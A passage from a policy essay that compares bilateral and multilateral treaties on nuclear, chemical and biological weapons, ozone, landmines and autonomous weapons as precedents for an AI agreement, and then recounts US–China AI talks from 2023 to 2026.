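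The trade penalty worked only while suppliers acted together. They formed an export group in 1975, but France, West Germany and others wanted to sell equipment that the United States, Canada and Australia wanted to withhold. The group stopped meeting for 13 years. Between 1977 and 1991, countries ratified the treaty at about half the rate they did in the periods before and after. The end of the Cold War probably explains some of the later rise, since it also ended several local disputes.

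In a 2015 study, Coe and Vaynman argue that the superpowers could manage to coerce a few countries only because most joined willingly. Coercion also required the two superpowers to keep working together. When Soviet intelligence detected preparations for a South African nuclear test in the late 1970s, Moscow told Washington, which pressed South Africa to stop. Gibbons finds much less of this cooperation after 2014. The United States and its allies generally sell nuclear technology only to countries that accept stricter modern inspections, but Egypt has refused these inspections and still obtained Russian and Chinese help with a power plant.

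### Chemical weapons, 1990–1997

Negotiators in Geneva had worked on a chemical weapons ban for ten years before the United States and the Soviet Union signed their own agreement. According to the Federation of American Scientists, a draft that Vice President George H. W. Bush presented in 1984 became the basis of the talks. The Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1989) reported that the two countries discussed technical problems privately and passed their recommendations to the 40-country conference.

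In June 1990, Bush and Mikhail Gorbachev signed an accord to stop making chemical weapons and destroy most of those they had. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Bilateral Destruction Agreement*, each side would destroy half its stockpile by the end of 1999, keep no more than 5,000 tons after 2002, and accept inspections. The United States had about 30,000 tons and Russia declared 40,000, so each would have to destroy more than 80% of its stockpile. SIPRI, a Swedish peace research institute, called the accord a clear signal to the conference to finish a global treaty.

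The accord never entered into force. Russia said it had converted some of its weapons plants to civilian production and would not open them to routine inspection. American officials feared that Russia could convert them back, according to *Arms Control and the U.S. Russian Relationship* (1996). Khripunov and Parshall (1999), in *US Assistance to Russian Chemical Weapons Destruction*, also blame rivalry among Russian agencies and a defense ministry that delayed handing over data.

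Meanwhile, Australia proposed compromises to the conference in March 1992, the conference's German chairman produced a complete text that June, and 130 countries signed the Chemical Weapons Convention in January 1993. According to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Senate Executive Report 104-33* (1996), the convention got around the dispute over converted plants by letting a country ask the other members for permission to convert a plant if it accepted international monitoring and limits on what the plant made. To avoid paying for inspections twice, the convention also let the United States and Russia rely on their bilateral inspections wherever those were already in place, but the bilateral arrangement never began.

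Other countries' ratifications of the Chemical Weapons Convention put pressure on the United States to join, although *Arms Control and the U.S. Russian Relationship* had predicted in 1996 that American ratification would bring in many countries that were waiting for Washington. In October 1996, Hungary became the 65th country to ratify, so the convention would enter into force in April 1997 whether or not the United States and Russia, the two largest possessors of chemical weapons, had joined. American chemical companies then faced restrictions on trade with members. The US Senate approved the convention five days before it took effect, and Russia ratified it that November.

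The 1990 accord probably hastened the convention, since other countries would have had little reason to sign while the two main possessors kept all their chemical weapons. But the convention's text did not come from the accord, and the two governments did not carry the accord out. The Arms Control Association's *Funding CW Demilitarization in Russia* points out that before the convention, they had no agreed timetable for destroying all their chemical weapons. Under the convention they destroyed their declared stocks, although Russia finished only in 2017 and the United States in 2023, after the original deadline of 2007.

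The unused accord even hindered US funding for Russian destruction plants. Congress would release the money only if the president certified that Russia was making progress on the bilateral agreements, which Moscow thought had lost much of their relevance once it joined the convention.

### Refrigerant gases, 2013–2016

Hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs) replaced refrigerants that damaged the ozone layer, but they are powerful greenhouse gases. In 2009, Micronesia and Mauritius proposed that the Montreal Protocol, the ozone treaty, cover HFCs. The United States, Canada and Mexico made a similar proposal every year from 2010. China, India and Brazil blocked formal negotiations, partly because they thought HFCs belonged under the climate treaties, under which developing countries had fewer obligations.

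Barack Obama and Xi Jinping met in California in June 2013 and agreed to work together to reduce HFCs through the Montreal Protocol. In October 2016, the protocol's members adopted the Kigali Amendment. More than 160 countries have since joined the amendment.

China was the largest producer of HFCs, so its change of position removed one of the main obstacles. The amendment still took more than three years, largely because India continued to object. India made its own proposal in 2015 and secured a later schedule, as the table shows.

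| Group | First limit | Final cut |
|---|---|---|
| Most developed countries | 10% cut in 2019 | 85% by 2036 |
| China and most developing countries | Freeze in 2024 | 80% by 2045 |
| India, Pakistan, Iran, Iraq and the Gulf states | Freeze in 2028 | 85% by 2047 |

Developing countries could also expect money from the Montreal Protocol's existing fund, and members will stop trading HFCs with non-members from 2033. Chemical companies that had patented substitutes supported the change, and the European Union adopted its own steep cuts in 2014. The understanding between Obama and Xi was probably necessary, at least for an agreement as early as 2016, but a treaty, a fund and a draft proposal already existed, and AI has none of these.

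### Paris, and a founder that left

In November 2014, Obama promised to cut American greenhouse gas emissions to 26–28% below 2005 levels by 2025, and Xi promised that China's carbon dioxide emissions would peak around 2030. Nearly every country adopted the Paris Agreement 13 months later. The agreement lets each government choose its own target but requires it to report on its progress and submit a new target every five years.

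The joint announcement had qualified the old division between rich and poor countries' duties with the phrase "in light of different national circumstances", and the same words appear in the Paris Agreement. But governments had already agreed in Warsaw in 2013 that each country would prepare its own contribution, and the European Union had announced its target a month before Obama and Xi announced theirs. The announcement therefore explains the compromise over rich and poor countries better than it explains the treaty's basic design. The announcement also helped the agreement take effect quickly. The United States and China joined on the same day in September 2016. By the figures used for the treaty, they produced 38% of the world's emissions, and the treaty needed members producing 55% to take effect.

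The United States has since left the Paris Agreement twice. Donald Trump announced the first withdrawal in 2017, and it took effect in November 2020. The country rejoined within a month of Joe Biden becoming president. Trump gave notice again in January 2025, and the second withdrawal took effect a year later.

No other country had followed the United States out of the Paris Agreement by early 2026. The remaining members still produce more than four-fifths of the world's emissions, and they continue to report and to set new targets. China kept its goal for 2030, and in 2020, while the first American withdrawal was pending, Xi also promised carbon neutrality before 2060. China's large solar and battery industries gave it reasons to continue even without the treaty, so the treaty explains only part of its behavior.

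The American half of the 2014 deal fared worse. US emissions in 2024 were only about a fifth below their 2005 level, and Trump cancelled $4 billion in pledges to the main climate fund for developing countries. A general rule can last after a founding country leaves, but it may not make that country keep its promises.

An AI agreement would lose more if the United States left. About 72% of the compute added since 2022 is there, so the remaining members would have at most 28% of it between them.

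### One text, signed one country at a time

The Artemis Accords followed a different route, in which the United States prepared a text with a few partners and then invited other countries to sign it unchanged. The accords are a political commitment on how to behave in space, especially on the Moon. Signatories promise to publish their plans, help astronauts in distress, share scientific data, and consult one another about "safety zones" around their equipment. The United States and seven partners signed in October 2020, and Oman became the 61st signatory in January 2026.

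Each government signs separately, usually at a small ceremony with American officials, and none can renegotiate the text. This combines the speed of bilateral diplomacy with the uniform terms of a multilateral agreement. Signing requires little of a country and may improve its chances of working with NASA, the American space agency, although projects require separate agreements.

The Accords may already have changed some countries' positions. They state the American view that extracting resources from the Moon is not in itself a claim to territory. Saudi Arabia signed in July 2022 and six months later gave notice that it would leave the 1979 Moon Agreement, which calls the Moon's resources the common heritage of mankind.

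China and Russia have not signed the Accords. They are planning their own lunar base and recruiting partners for it, and American law has restricted NASA's cooperation with China since 2011. A few countries, including Thailand and Senegal, have joined both projects. The Accords have spread one set of rules to dozens of countries without binding the other main competitor. That is tolerable on the Moon, where few missions yet come near one another, but a limit on frontier AI that left out China would be much less useful.

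### A draft treaty for AI

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is the fullest current design for an AI agreement, and it starts with the United States and China. The paper comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit that considers superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at every cognitive task, likely to cause human extinction. The draft agreement would halt progress toward superintelligence for as long as safety research needs, possibly decades.

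In Scher and colleagues' proposal, the United States and China would be the first members of an executive council that governs the agreement. The council could later admit countries with significant power or particular leverage over AI development. It would be kept small so that few governments have to consent when the rules need changing.

The draft bans training runs of more than 10^24 operations and requires approval and monitoring for those above 10^22. Nobody could keep more than 16 H100s, or their equivalent, outside monitored sites. Sixteen H100s running at 40% of their rated speed would need about five years to reach the upper limit. The draft also restricts research, because better algorithms have cut the computing needed for a given ability about threefold each year. At that pace, a task that needs 18 chips today could be done with two chips in two years.

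Scher and colleagues think a deal between two countries would be enough only for a short time. They estimate that a pause by the United States alone might gain six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a US–China pause without global enforcement might last a couple of years before developers elsewhere caught up. They expect most governments to join the agreement once they understand the danger. Members would get security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. Outsiders would face export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, then sanctions, and finally action to disrupt any project that came close to superintelligence.

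Chips make this trade penalty unusually strong, as long as the few countries that supply them cooperate. But the draft relies on such inducements only after assuming that both founders are already frightened enough to stop their own companies. Scher and colleagues concede that neither was in mid-2025, so they propose stages that begin with transparency and confidence-building.

In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk on an earlier version of the draft, Scher (2025) cites the nuclear, chemical and ozone treaties as partial precedents. He says AI is harder to govern, partly because private companies develop it and far more money is at stake. He puts the market for ozone-damaging chemicals at about $10 billion when governments restricted them, and Nvidia's stock market value at $4 trillion. This comparison exaggerates the gap because it sets yearly sales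 against the value of a whole company, but the gap is large on any measure.

### Coalitions of middle powers

Other proposals start without the two largest developers. In late 2025, Alex Amadori and colleagues suggested that middle powers could agree among themselves to prohibit superintelligence and could restrict trade with countries that refused. The pressure would grow with each new member until the United States and China preferred to join.

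The reasoning about the trade penalty also applies if the founders are middle powers. These countries have little compute, but the Netherlands makes the essential lithography machines, Japan supplies other equipment and materials, and South Korea makes most of the fast memory that AI chips need. If they acted together, they could slow both leading countries within a year or two.

These countries also depend on the United States for their defense, as South Korea did when Washington made it give up a plutonium plant. An American government that opposed the coalition could threaten to withdraw that protection, and China could restrict exports of the minerals their factories need. The plan would probably work only if one of the two large powers was sympathetic or at least divided.

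A less confrontational idea is for middle powers to pool their money, chips and researchers to build advanced models of their own. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said at Davos in January 2026 that his country was cooperating with other democracies on AI so that it would not have to choose between dominant powers and giant technology companies. A shared project could get its members included when others write the rules. It would also add another frontier developer whose restraint any later agreement would need.

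### Rules that suit the founders

Two countries that start an agreement may write rules that mainly protect their own position. The Non-Proliferation Treaty let the countries that drafted it keep their nuclear weapons. In the chemical weapons talks, the United States at first wanted to keep about 2% of its stockpile until every country able to make such weapons had joined.

The draft AI agreement could create a similar division. It permits the use of existing models, many of which exceed its limit on training computation. Scher and colleagues use estimates that put DeepSeek-R1 at about four times the limit and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B at about five times. Anyone can download those two models. The leading American companies' closed models took far more computation, and those companies could keep selling them while a newcomer in India or France could not legally train anything on the same scale.

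One reply is that the founders would give up the most. The limit on training would apply to them too, unlike the ban on acquiring nuclear weapons, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the United States would lose its technological lead. Scher adds that a misaligned superintelligence (one whose goals conflict with human interests) would also kill its makers, so founders would have no reason to exempt themselves. Only governments that share his view of the danger will accept this argument.

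Unequal rules can also benefit the countries they disadvantage. Gibbons cites a 1962 United Nations inquiry that suggested governments would give up nuclear weapons largely because others would do the same. A country that fears a nuclear-armed neighbor gains from that neighbor's promise to give up nuclear weapons, even if the superpowers keep theirs.

Founders sometimes have to offer other countries better terms, too. Many governments objected to the United States' plan to keep 2% of its chemical weapons, and Bush dropped it in May 1991. They had leverage because Washington needed their signatures for a worldwide ban. Middle powers that make chips or chipmaking equipment would have similar leverage over an AI agreement, while countries that make neither would have very little.

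Much would depend on who decides when the restrictions end. Scher and colleagues suggest conditions for ending them, such as years of success in solving alignment problems, but leave the details open. At first, only the United States and China would sit on the council. The Non-Proliferation Treaty gave all its members a say, after 25 years, in how long it would last. In 1995 they extended it indefinitely, and Gibbons finds that the disarmament many of them expected has not followed.

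## How well multilateral agreements have done

The argument against talks with single countries seems to depend on agreements among many countries lasting longer and having more effect. Multilateral treaties do tend to last longer, at least formally, since they stay in force when a member leaves. But the largest study of whether they have more effect found discouraging results.

### What 224 studies found

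Hoffman, Baral and colleagues (2022), in *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*, reviewed the statistical research on what treaties have achieved. They found 224 studies among 24,096 records and pooled 82 of the stronger ones. Those 82 contained 199 estimates of the effects of 53 treaties, each with more than two members.

The studies measured things as different as child labor and migration, so the results needed a common scale. Poirier and Hoffman explain in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work* that the team converted each result to a Z-statistic, normally the estimated effect divided by its standard error (a measure of uncertainty). Suppose a treaty cuts a pollutant by 4% and the standard error is 2 percentage points. The Z-statistic is 2, and researchers would usually conclude that the cut was not due to chance. If poorer data raised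 the standard error to 4 points, the same cut would have a Z-statistic of only 1, and researchers could not draw that conclusion.

Only treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects. The study found that treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and security had no measurable effect on average. Some treaties may have done harm. The UN Convention on the Rights of the Child had the worst results, including more child labor. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that repressive governments sign human rights treaties for diplomatic credit and face few consequences for ignoring them.

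Outside trade and finance, enforcement, including penalties such as financial sanctions and expulsion, was the only treaty design feature associated with better results. Complaint procedures, oversight and transparency rules made no measurable difference. In Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?*, Poirier adds that enforcement made no difference to trade and finance treaties. A likely reason is that a country can respond to a broken trade promise by closing its own market, whatever penalties the treaty includes.

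Treaties from larger negotiating forums tended to have weaker effects, perhaps because governments weaken a text until everyone can accept it. Poirier and Hoffman call this pattern only suggestive, but it counts against the idea that agreements work better with more parties.

Effects were also largest around the time of signing. In Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes*, Hoffman reports much smaller effects from ratification and none from a treaty's entry into force. He thinks treaties work mainly by changing what governments regard as normal. Alternatively, governments may sign when they have already decided to change policy, so that the change is wrongly attributed to the treaty.

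That problem affects nearly all research on treaties, because researchers can't assign countries to them at random. Suppose 48 of a treaty's 60 members cut a pollutant, but only 8 of 40 non-members do. The treaty appears to raise the share of countries making cuts from 20% to 80%. But if 45 of those 48 members had planned the cut anyway, the treaty caused only three cuts. Bias can also make treaties look less effective than they are, since governments may write them about the problems that are hardest to solve.

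The study does not show whether bilateral agreements do better, because the published analysis covers only agreements among more than two states. *International law's effects on health and its social determinants* (Hoffman, Hughsam and colleagues, 2016) set out a plan that included bilateral agreements but limited the search to effects on health and on related social conditions, such as poverty, trade and armed conflict. A treaty that made two armies scrap their missiles might not have counted as a success unless it also affected health or one of those conditions.

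A finding of no measurable effect can also result from too little research, as Poirier and Hoffman acknowledge. Treaties that nearly every country has joined are especially hard to study because few non-members remain for comparison. The Montreal Protocol, which most people would name first as a success, is one of these treaties.

### The ozone treaty

Scientists warned in 1974 that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the ozone layer, which blocks harmful sunlight. Governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol in 1987, and every country has since joined. Its members have phased out about 99% of the main ozone-damaging chemicals. According to a scientific assessment published in January 2023, ozone should return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world and about 2066 over Antarctica.

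The original terms would not have achieved this. They required developed countries to halve their CFC production and use by the end of the 1990s, and chlorine in the upper atmosphere would have kept rising under those limits. In 1990, the members agreed to end CFC use entirely by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the date for developed countries to 1996. They could move quickly because the protocol lets them tighten limits on chemicals it already covers without a new round of ratifications. If consensus fails, a two-thirds vote is enough if it includes majorities of both developed and developing members. No vote has been needed so far, but the possibility of one probably discourages holdouts.

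The Montreal Protocol also gave countries economic reasons to join. Those that stayed out faced trade restrictions, and a fund created in 1990 has since approved more than $4 billion for developing countries. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992, after both had demanded such help. When Russia missed the 1996 deadline to stop making CFCs, the members restricted its exports of the chemicals, and donors paid to close its factories, which ended production in 2000.

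Members cannot easily evade air measurements. In 2018, scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11, one of the banned gases, had been rising since about 2012. Using data from stations in South Korea and Japan, they traced roughly half the increase to eastern China. Chinese authorities moved against illegal producers, and by 2019 global emissions had fallen sharply. Scientists detected the breach without a foreign inspector entering a factory, but this took about six years, and the response window in Gan's model of an AI pause was never longer than 12 months. Air measurements also cannot detect a secret training run.

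James Murdoch and Todd Sandler argued in 1997 that the Montreal Protocol had mostly recorded cuts that countries would have made anyway, since many had reduced their CFC use before its limits applied, and by more than it required. Their argument explains rich countries' cuts in the late 1980s better than it explains the complete phase-out that followed, which included countries like China and India while their use was still growing. CFCs were also an easier problem than most, because a few companies made most of them and some were already developing substitutes.

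### The ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972. Like the Non-Proliferation Treaty, it grew out of identical American and Soviet drafts. It bans countries from developing, making or stockpiling biological weapons, but it has no inspectors. A member that suspects cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France each have a veto.

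The United States had already given up its offensive biological weapons program in 1969, so the Biological Weapons Convention required it to change little. The Soviet Union expanded its own program after signing. The program eventually involved tens of thousands of people, and much of the work took place in Biopreparat, an organization that posed as a civilian drug developer. In April 1979, anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, deaths the Soviet government blamed on contaminated meat.

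American officials suspected the violation, but Western governments learned how large the program was only when one of its leading scientists, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989. Boris Yeltsin admitted the violation in 1992. No member had taken the matter to the Security Council, where Moscow could have vetoed any action. Russia became the first country to use that procedure in 2022, when it accused the United States and Ukraine, and only China voted with it.

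Efforts to add inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention failed. In 1992, Britain, Russia and the United States agreed to visit one another's sites, but the visits stopped within a few years because Russia would not open its military laboratories. A wider negotiation began in 1995. The United States rejected the draft in 2001, saying that inspectors would miss cheating while exposing commercial secrets and work on defenses against biological attack.

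The Biological Weapons Convention still has nearly 190 members, and its wording covers any germ or toxin that has no peaceful justification, so it applies to new ones without amendment. No government openly defends having biological weapons. But for most of its first two decades, the convention failed to restrain the Soviet Union, which had helped write it and had the largest program. Verification would have been just as difficult in a treaty between Washington and Moscow alone.

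### Leaving the landmine treaty

In 1996, talks under a consensus rule produced only weak limits on landmines, so Canada invited willing governments to separate talks on a complete ban on antipersonnel mines. They finished the 1997 landmine treaty in 14 months. The United States, Russia, China and India stayed out. Members have since destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines.

No country left for 26 years. Five then left within two months of one another, after giving the required six months' notice.

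| Country | Notice given | Withdrawal took effect |
|---|---|---|
| Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
| Finland | 10 July 2025 | 10 January 2026 |
| Poland | 20 August 2025 | 20 February 2026 |

All five border Russia and cited the danger it posed after it invaded Ukraine. Ukraine announced in July 2025 that it was suspending the treaty. The treaty has no provision for suspension and does not let a country complete its withdrawal while it is at war. Norway, which also borders Russia, stayed in.

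The mine ban still binds about 160 countries. The five that left also belong to an older, weaker agreement that requires them to record minefields and to mark or fence many of them. They had destroyed their stocks, so they must make or buy new mines, much as the United States had to rebuild its intermediate-range missiles after the INF Treaty lapsed.

If one departure had ended the landmine treaty, it would have lasted just under 27 years, slightly less than the ABM Treaty. Countries left mainly because of the weapons held by countries outside the treaty, which was also the main reason the United States withdrew from the ABM Treaty. Having more than 160 members did not prevent this, because the country that the departing members feared had never joined.

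*The Breakdown of International Treaties*, an article in the Notre Dame Law Review, suggests that treaties are fragile if they met little domestic opposition at the start. Governments that fought hard over a treaty tend to have organized groups at home that will defend it later. The article's examples of fragile treaties include both bilateral investment treaties and the multilateral treaty that created the International Criminal Court, while its example of a durable agreement is the world trade system. The landmine ban fits this pattern fairly well, since it was popular and most European governments gave up little by joining. Finland fits less well, because it argued about the ban for years before joining in 2012.

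| | Montreal Protocol | Biological Weapons Convention | Landmine treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| How breaches come to light | National reports and air measurements | Mostly defectors and spies | National reports and monitoring by campaigners |
| Penalty for staying out | Trade restrictions | None | None |
| How members can tighten the rules | A vote can bind everyone on chemicals already covered | Amendments bind only those who accept | Amendments bind only those who accept |
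| Great powers outside | None | None | United States, Russia, China |

### Twelve years of talks on autonomous weapons

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets by itself once someone has activated it. Since 2014, governments have discussed limits on such weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the same treaty whose mine talks disappointed Canada. The CCW's 128 parties make decisions by consensus.

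If each of the 128 governments had an independent 1% chance of blocking a decision, there would be about a 28% chance that none of them blocked it, compared with 98% for two governments. In practice, objections are less random. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) blames years of stalemate largely on a few states that use the consensus rule to prevent progress.

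Talks on autonomous weapons made some progress before the review conference of November 2026. According to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026), a group of government experts had agreed on the elements of a possible instrument, but not on whether it would be legally binding. In October, 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee supported a resolution calling for negotiations. Campaigners wanted the conference to start the negotiations and set a one-year deadline.

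Midway through the week, Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* counted 98 supporters. Ziegler's (2026) *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* records that the United States was among those that opposed a mandate to negotiate a binding ban. Russia had argued for years that the existing laws of war are sufficient, and India had called a binding instrument premature. China had supported a ban in principle, but only on weapons that nobody could stop once they had started, a definition so narrow that it would cover few real weapons.

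The conference ended early on 21 November with a compromise. The experts have two years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal force, and they could recommend a binding protocol. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said the way to a binding instrument was "still open", according to Anews. The UN Secretary-General had wanted governments to conclude one by the end of 2026. The International Committee of the Red Cross called the outcome a missed opportunity. Because the experts can only recommend, any party could still block a binding protocol in 2028.

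If all 98 supporters were parties to the CCW, they made up more than three-quarters of its members. A two-thirds rule like the ozone treaty's would have let them start negotiations, although the United States could still have rejected the result. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, by contrast, needed nobody else's consent for their statement on military AI.

The 98 could also negotiate elsewhere, as Canada and its partners did over mines. They would probably get a stronger treaty, but without the main military powers. Such a treaty can still somewhat influence countries that don't join. The United States never joined the landmine ban, but it used almost no antipersonnel mines in the three decades after the 1991 Gulf War. However, it had little need for them, while autonomous weapons are far more useful to modern armies.

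### The first UN Global Dialogue on AI

The UN has also created a forum on civilian AI that is open to every government. Its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* counts more than 3,000 participants, including over 60 ministers and delegations from 163 countries. The United States took part at a lower level. A senior adviser from the White House science office spoke about AI adoption and economic growth (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*).

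Governments and other participants had different priorities for the UN Global Dialogue, whose organizers received more than 1,500 written submissions beforehand. ITU's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026) reports that governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, meaning help for countries to develop and use AI. Most other groups put safety first. Governments are unlikely to agree on limits to AI development in a forum where most of them want more access to AI.

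The dialogue mainly produced a non-binding summary written by its two chairs. Governments also heard the first report from a UN scientific panel of 40 experts, which warned that safeguards were falling behind AI's abilities. The panel's chairs declined to recommend policies because they thought doing so would politicize their evidence.

One organizational idea was a "Dialogue of Dialogues" that would connect existing efforts on AI. *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026), a comment from the London think tank Chatham House, argues that it could produce shared terminology, comparable risk categories and compatible incident reports. Costa Rica suggested reaching a minimum standard of this kind by 2027. But according to the comment, the process cannot bind the United States or China. Its future is also uncertain, because the General Assembly has so far authorized only one more session, in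 New York in May 2027.

Natorski (2025), in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, finds the same pattern across other forums. Companies and campaigners take part, but governments decide, and they mostly produce political commitments. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI is binding but excludes national defense.

These meetings should not be held to the standard of a treaty. Some participants Tanner and colleagues heard in July saw the Geneva session as the first real chance for poorer countries to influence AI governance. A common vocabulary for AI incidents would also help Washington and Beijing, whose incident channel will need one.

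### Why governments have agreed on so little

In *The Early Death of International AI Governance*, Leicht blames the interests of the leading countries. He argues that the United States needs little from other governments on AI, since it could restrict its own developers by law and has no AI rules that it wants others to copy. Both leading countries would have to reveal secrets to prove compliance. A proposal led by China would fail without American support, and middle powers have neither the leverage nor the expertise to force the issue.

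Leicht adds that governments' views of AI change faster than diplomats can negotiate. The European Union began writing its AI Act as a technical law about products. When AI became a major political issue, heads of government reopened settled compromises, and the law nearly failed. Treaty negotiations that began with deepfakes and ended with military power would probably run into the same trouble.

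Events since he wrote have mostly supported him. He expected the United States to be interested in little beyond bilateral bargaining, and its most important AI talks in 2026 have been with China. The United States does join larger groups when they serve its aims. Its Pax Silica, a nonbinding declaration on securing the supply of chips, AI and rare minerals, had 24 signatories by the summer. Twenty-nine countries signed an agreement to create China's rival World AI Cooperation Organization. Neither group is known to limit what the country leading it may develop.

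But the need to reveal secrets hinders bilateral deals just as much. The agreements Leicht admires also had few parties. Five powers signed the Washington Naval Treaty in 1922, after a naval race had become too expensive for Britain and unnecessary for the United States. Iran and six other countries made the nuclear deal of 2015, which the United States left three years later. His argument therefore supports narrow deals among the countries that matter, and he does not claim that they will last.

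A longer Chatham House study reaches a similar conclusion, but it cites Leicht, so the two are not independent. It predicts that durable cooperation will come only after a crisis has made inaction more damaging to politicians than coordination. It also discusses the weakness of public institutions more than Leicht does. Britain gave its AI Safety Institute £100 million for its first two years, which is less than the major AI companies spend in a week, according to the study. Governments with so little expertise rely on developers to tell them what the models can do, and they struggle to agree on a danger that none of them can measure.

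The historical record partly supports this explanation. The Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986, and the Soviet government said nothing publicly for two days. Five months later, governments adopted a treaty requiring countries to report nuclear accidents that might affect others. But the treaty did not make anyone's reactors safer. The Covid-19 pandemic was a much larger crisis, yet governments took more than three years to negotiate an agreement, and by then the United States was leaving the World Health Organization. A crisis seems to help governments agree quickly to promises that require little of them, but it helps much less with demanding ones. And if an AI crisis were as severe as Scher and his colleagues fear, governments would have no chance to negotiate afterwards.

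Turbov (2026), in *Beyond the AI arms race*, thinks the record of multilateral agreements looks bleak only to people who expect a grand bargain. His team at Cambridge's Bennett School of Public Policy analyzed 1,041 policy documents issued over a decade by bodies including the UN, NATO and the African Union. They found that the bodies had arrived at similar priorities, including accountability, data protection and help for workers, without negotiating them. The team had expected to find rival blocs with incompatible rules.

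Regional bodies use different methods to keep AI decisions open to challenge. The Asia-Pacific forum APEC relies on officials, who must approve a system before it is used. The Southeast Asian group ASEAN wants citizens to know when AI has affected a decision about them. The African Union asks for explanations that make sense in local terms. Turbov thinks these rules serve the same function, and he expects this kind of agreement to outlast a negotiated one because no change of government can cancel it.

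His evidence is what organizations have written, and governments may act differently. The documents are also not fully independent, since the G20 took its AI principles from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. More importantly, rules that countries would adopt anyway fail the first test of a lasting effect. Countries can converge on protecting personal data because each gains from doing so even if others do not. A limit on frontier AI is harder to agree on, because each country may want one only if its rivals accept it too, and similar policy documents do not assure it that they will.

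Leicht's explanation fits the autonomous weapons talks best. Nearly 100 governments wanted a binding ban, but several of the countries with the most to lose from one did not. The ozone treaty also fits, since the United States wanted limits on CFCs and pressed others to accept them. The decision due in 2028 will be a modest test of the three explanations. A binding protocol that the United States accepted without a prior disaster would count against both Leicht and Chatham House, while a voluntary text would be consistent with all three.

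## The United States and China on AI, 2023 to 2026

American and Chinese officials have held at least two rounds of formal talks on AI, in Geneva in May 2024 and in New York in September 2026. A new American president took office between the two rounds. The two countries' presidents have also discussed AI at summits, after which each government usually publishes its own account. A promise that both governments report is much better evidence of an agreement than a promise that only one reports.

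### Geneva and Lima

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Woodside, California, on 15 November 2023, and both governments announced they would begin official talks on AI. The White House said the talks would address the risks of advanced systems. China's account listed the talks among several areas of cooperation, including counternarcotics, but gave no specific purpose for them.

The first round took place in Geneva six months later, on 14 May 2024. Officials from the White House and the State Department led the American delegation, and the Chinese foreign ministry's head of North American affairs led the Chinese one. Both sides called the exchange constructive but announced no agreement and no date for a second round. Each also reported complaints that the other left out. Washington said it had raised China's misuse of AI. Beijing said it had protested against American restrictions on its AI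 industry and had argued that the United Nations should be the main channel for governing the technology.

Biden and Xi went further in Lima on 16 November 2024, two months before Biden left office. They affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and that both countries should develop military AI prudently. Both governments' accounts included the promise about nuclear weapons. In May, Paul Dean, an American arms control official, had publicly urged China and Russia to make this promise, as the United States, Britain and France already had. China's agreement was a small diplomatic gain for Washington, even if it did not change how either country planned to use its weapons.

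### A gap and a new start

The Geneva talks never had a second round. Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025, and when he met Xi in South Korea that October, they dealt mainly with tariffs, rare earths and fentanyl.

In May 2026, Trump and Xi met in Beijing and created a Board of Trade and a Board of Investment. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) lists better communication about AI risks among the combined results of that meeting and the next, but the specific commitments on AI date from September.

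Official talks on AI resumed in New York on 20 September, three days before Xi's state visit to Washington. They were part of trade negotiations between Vice-Premier He Lifeng and two American officials, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Trade Representative Jamieson Greer. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) covers AI in a single sentence at the end.

Trump did not sound eager for new AI rules. Before the summit, he wrote that AI would be a big topic but "I want to leave it exactly where it is", and that China felt the same way, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). At the White House, Xi said the two countries had a responsibility to keep AI under human control.

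The two governments published their results on 25 and 26 September. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) quotes the passages on AI from both texts, and *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (The Korea Times, 2026) adds the American claim about terminology.

| | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
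| Status | The two countries "established" it | They agreed to establish it |
| Subject | Risks and benefits | Risks and benefits |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Incident channel | Agreed to establish one | Agreed to establish one |
| Term for the technology | The leaders agreed to say "super intelligence" | "AI" |

The texts match on every important point. Trump uses "superintelligence" (SI) for all AI, so the two governments probably mean the same thing. But researchers use the term for AI far smarter than people, so an American official could in theory argue that an "SI incident" covers only the most advanced systems.

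CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that the two leaders also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications. That could matter as much as the AI channel, since the two governments would probably handle an incident involving a military system through military contacts.

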